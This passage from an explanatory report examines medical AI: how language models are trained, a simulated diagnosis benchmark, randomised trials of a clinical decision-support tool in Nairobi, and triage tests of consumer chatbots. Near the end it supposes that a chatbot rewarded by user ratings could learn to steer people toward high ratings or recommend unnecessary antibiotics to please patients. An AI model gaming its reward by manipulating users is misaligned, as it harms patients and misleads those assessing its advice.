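If a passage begins "The patient was short of" and continues with "breath", a model that gave "breath" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. The label is the next word, which Shalev-Shwartz calls a "fake label". These labels come from what people write about medicine, including their mistakes.

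The developer then collects questions with good written answers, some by physicians, and trains the model to imitate the answers, usually with the same loss. This is supervised training in the ordinary sense and the step most like Watson's training.

In the last stage, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people, from an automatic grader with a marking scheme, or from a "reward model" that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. A common formula for the reward model is

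probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

A lead of one point means that the reward model expects raters to choose A 73% of the time.

| Step | Is it supervised? | What serves as the label |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Only in a loose sense | The next word |
| Imitating written answers | Yes | The answer somebody wrote |
| Fitting a reward model | Yes | The answer a rater preferred |
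| Training on scores | No, it is reinforcement learning | None, because a score only rates the model's own answer |

These labels don't normally record what happened to a patient who followed the advice. Watson's labels had the same gap.

Some medical products involve no extra training. AI Consult, which checks clinicians' work at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, ran on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. Penda adapted the model by writing a prompt with Kenyan guidelines and examples of suitable responses (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

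### Difficult diagnoses in a simulation

The best of these systems now do much better than general physicians on hard diagnostic cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which has several simulated doctors propose, debate and check diagnoses. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. In more typical emergency cases, it was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%.

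The cases were simulations built from written records. Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, describe the procedure:

1. The system gets a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis.
2. It asks questions or orders tests. A "gatekeeper" program answers from the full case, and makes up a realistic result if the record doesn't contain the test.
3. The system commits to a diagnosis, and a "judge" program compares it with the recorded one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

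Chance can't explain the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians on the hard cases. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that there were 304 of these cases, so the held-out guarantee has a margin of about 8 percentage points. The published results combine the validation and test cases. If Microsoft used the validation cases to choose between versions, the scores may be slightly too high, but probably not by enough to matter.

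The choice of physicians for comparison matters more. Park reports that general physicians without reference materials were right in only 22% of the hard cases, so textbooks and internet searches raised their score by 14 points. King and Nori's earlier announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), put the system's accuracy at more than four times that of physicians, but the ratio is 2.3 when physicians can use references. Hospitals would also normally give such cases to specialists or a team, and the study tested neither.

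The simulation also leaves out much of a doctor's job. The gatekeeper answers every question from a complete record, whereas patients forget things and misunderstand questions. Every journal case ends in a diagnosis worth publishing, so the cases can't show how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone who has a common one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

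### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

The best evidence from real care comes from Penda, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see patients. AI Consult reads their notes as they write and shows a green, yellow or red light. A red light opens a warning they must acknowledge. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped catch an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

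In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. Korom and colleagues analysed nearly 40,000 visits, and a panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This implies that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

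These gains are large, but they are based on physicians' ratings of the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so better record-keeping may explain part of the improvement. The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Much depended on how staff used the tool, as with the sepsis alert in Cleveland. At first, clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved about as often as colleagues for whom the software ran silently. Penda then coached the clinicians who had AI Consult and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of their visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group.

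The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red light for treatment, and in 34% of those that ended with a green one. A clinician who took a green light as approval would have missed many errors.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they had not improved, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call.

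### The randomised follow-up

The main outcome of a second trial at Penda was patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. The system again used GPT-4o. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
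| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and one clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. Still, as in the Saudi sepsis trial, the benefit appears only after adjustment.

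Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had AI Consult. But the trial found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics. Only 315 patients were included in that comparison, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* has an accurate headline but leaves out the main result.

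The tool seems reasonably safe. Reviewers rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They attributed no death or hospital admission to the tool. However, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool may also save a little money, since the model cost about four US cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

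### Do chatbots recognise an emergency?

AI Consult advises a clinician who has examined the patient and can catch its errors, while a consumer chatbot advises the patient directly, without that check.

In an independent test, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, often gave advice that wasn't urgent enough. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as race and sex (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The chatbot chose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead. It also recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

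The 52% figure is less general than it sounds because the 64 responses covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Treating them as 64 independent emergencies would be like treating each hourly row in the sepsis data as a separate patient. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses.

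In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 descriptions to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only one version of each description, so the fair comparison is with ChatGPT Health's results on those versions alone.

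| Test on the four emergency descriptions | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, all 16 versions | 52% |
| ChatGPT Health, the matching version only | 25% (1 of 4) |
| Six other models, original prompt | 17% (8 of 48) |
| Six other models, patient-style message, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Six other models, patient-style message, answer in prose | 50% |

Letting the models answer in prose raised their error rate from 21% to 50%. All the prose answers counted as errors told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which is more urgent than "within 24 to 48 hours" but less urgent than "go now". In an earlier experiment on a different asthma case, prose had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option when it had to answer with a letter, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in prose.

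It is hard to say whether newer models are safer. On all 60 descriptions, the six models chose an acceptable level of urgency 82% of the time with the original prompt, compared with 80% for ChatGPT Health. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested later models on a different set of questions, about breathing problems. Advice in high-risk cases wasn't urgent enough in 8% of responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. Those figures look better than 52%, but the cases may have been easier.

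### Wrong answers that look right

A chatbot's explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then said the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure and advised against urgency. A reader without medical training would probably find this explanation careful and balanced.

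Chatbots' stated confidence is also little help in identifying wrong answers. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 23 responses to emergencies, and rated their confidence as high every time. But they also rated it as high for nearly 96% of all answers.

Physicians who grade such answers may also approve ones that a benchmark counts as errors. A physician who checked a sample for Fraile Navarro and colleagues rated 20 of 23 answers clinically safe. But on 15 disputed answers, the urgency the physician chose fell within the benchmark's accepted range only six times. It isn't clear whether the physician or the benchmark was right. A model trained on that physician's ratings would learn a different standard from one trained on the benchmark's.

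### Race, money and patients' own words

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference in ChatGPT Health's advice by race, but their test was too small to rule out an important one. The advice wasn't urgent enough in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for White patients. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 against them. In one version of the diabetes case, the advice wasn't urgent enough in four of eight responses for Black patients and one of eight for White patients. If race had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

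The test varied barriers to care, such as problems with insurance, transport or work, but not income itself. These barriers had no significant effect either, though the estimates were again imprecise. Earlier studies found that general-purpose language models changed their advice with a patient's race or sex, so the question remains open.

Auditing a chatbot for this kind of bias is much easier than auditing Optum's algorithm, because a researcher can change one word in a patient's description and compare the answers, without patient records. But this method only detects whether the chatbot responds to the changed word, so it would miss a chatbot that gave worse advice about an illness that mainly affects one group.

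A further difficulty is that ordinary people leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice, according to research that Ramaswamy and colleagues cite. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji says he thinks human clinicians are still better at real-world triage.

Missing facts may reduce accuracy more than informal wording does. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote the descriptions in a patient's voice without removing any facts, accuracy fell only from 82% to 79%. ChatGPT Health's accuracy was 78% when the description included test results and examination findings, but 55% when it included only symptoms and history, which is usually all a person at home can provide. The studies scored accuracy differently, so this comparison is rough.

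More information didn't always help, though. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses when the case included no laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal ones, even though the results had no bearing on the danger. In borderline cases, adding that family or friends had played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, although most stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

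### Where the comparison with older tools breaks down

A chatbot's sensitivity varies with the illness and the way people ask about it, whereas the sepsis alert has a single sensitivity at each hospital and threshold. The held-out guarantee is of little use for chatbots, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything people will ask. ChatGPT Health's results on strokes did not predict its results on asthma.

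Errors are also harder to count in free text than in sepsis alerts. An alert either fires or doesn't, but someone has to decide what a free-text answer recommended. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models to do this, and the models' classifications differed for 11.5% of the prose answers to patient-style messages.

Language models are easier to adapt than Watson was. Penda's clinicians complained that AI Consult suggested drugs they couldn't get, as Watson had in China. But Penda could add local guidelines to the prompt without retraining the model. It could also replace GPT-4o with a newer model, since the tool works with any language model. A better model might help patients more, but the trial's results wouldn't automatically apply to it.

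Training by reward brings a risk that older tools mostly avoided. A chatbot that trains on whole conversations can change the cases it will face, because its answers affect what the user writes next. The models covered by the 2020 theorem are fitted to fixed records and can't do this. If users' ratings supply the reward, the chatbot could learn to steer people towards giving high ratings.

At Penda, patients whose clinicians gave them inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medication they felt they needed, even if they didn't need it. A system rewarded for keeping patients satisfied could therefore learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

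Automatic graders avoid that problem but may have their own biases. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits in the first Penda study showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians' ratings showed 12.7%. Korom and colleagues suggest that AI Consult may have led clinicians to write notes that language models score highly. The physicians' figure could also be too low, because inconsistent ratings tend to hide real differences. A developer who used GPT-4.1's ratings as a reward would need to know which explanation was right, and only a comparison with patients' outcomes could show that.
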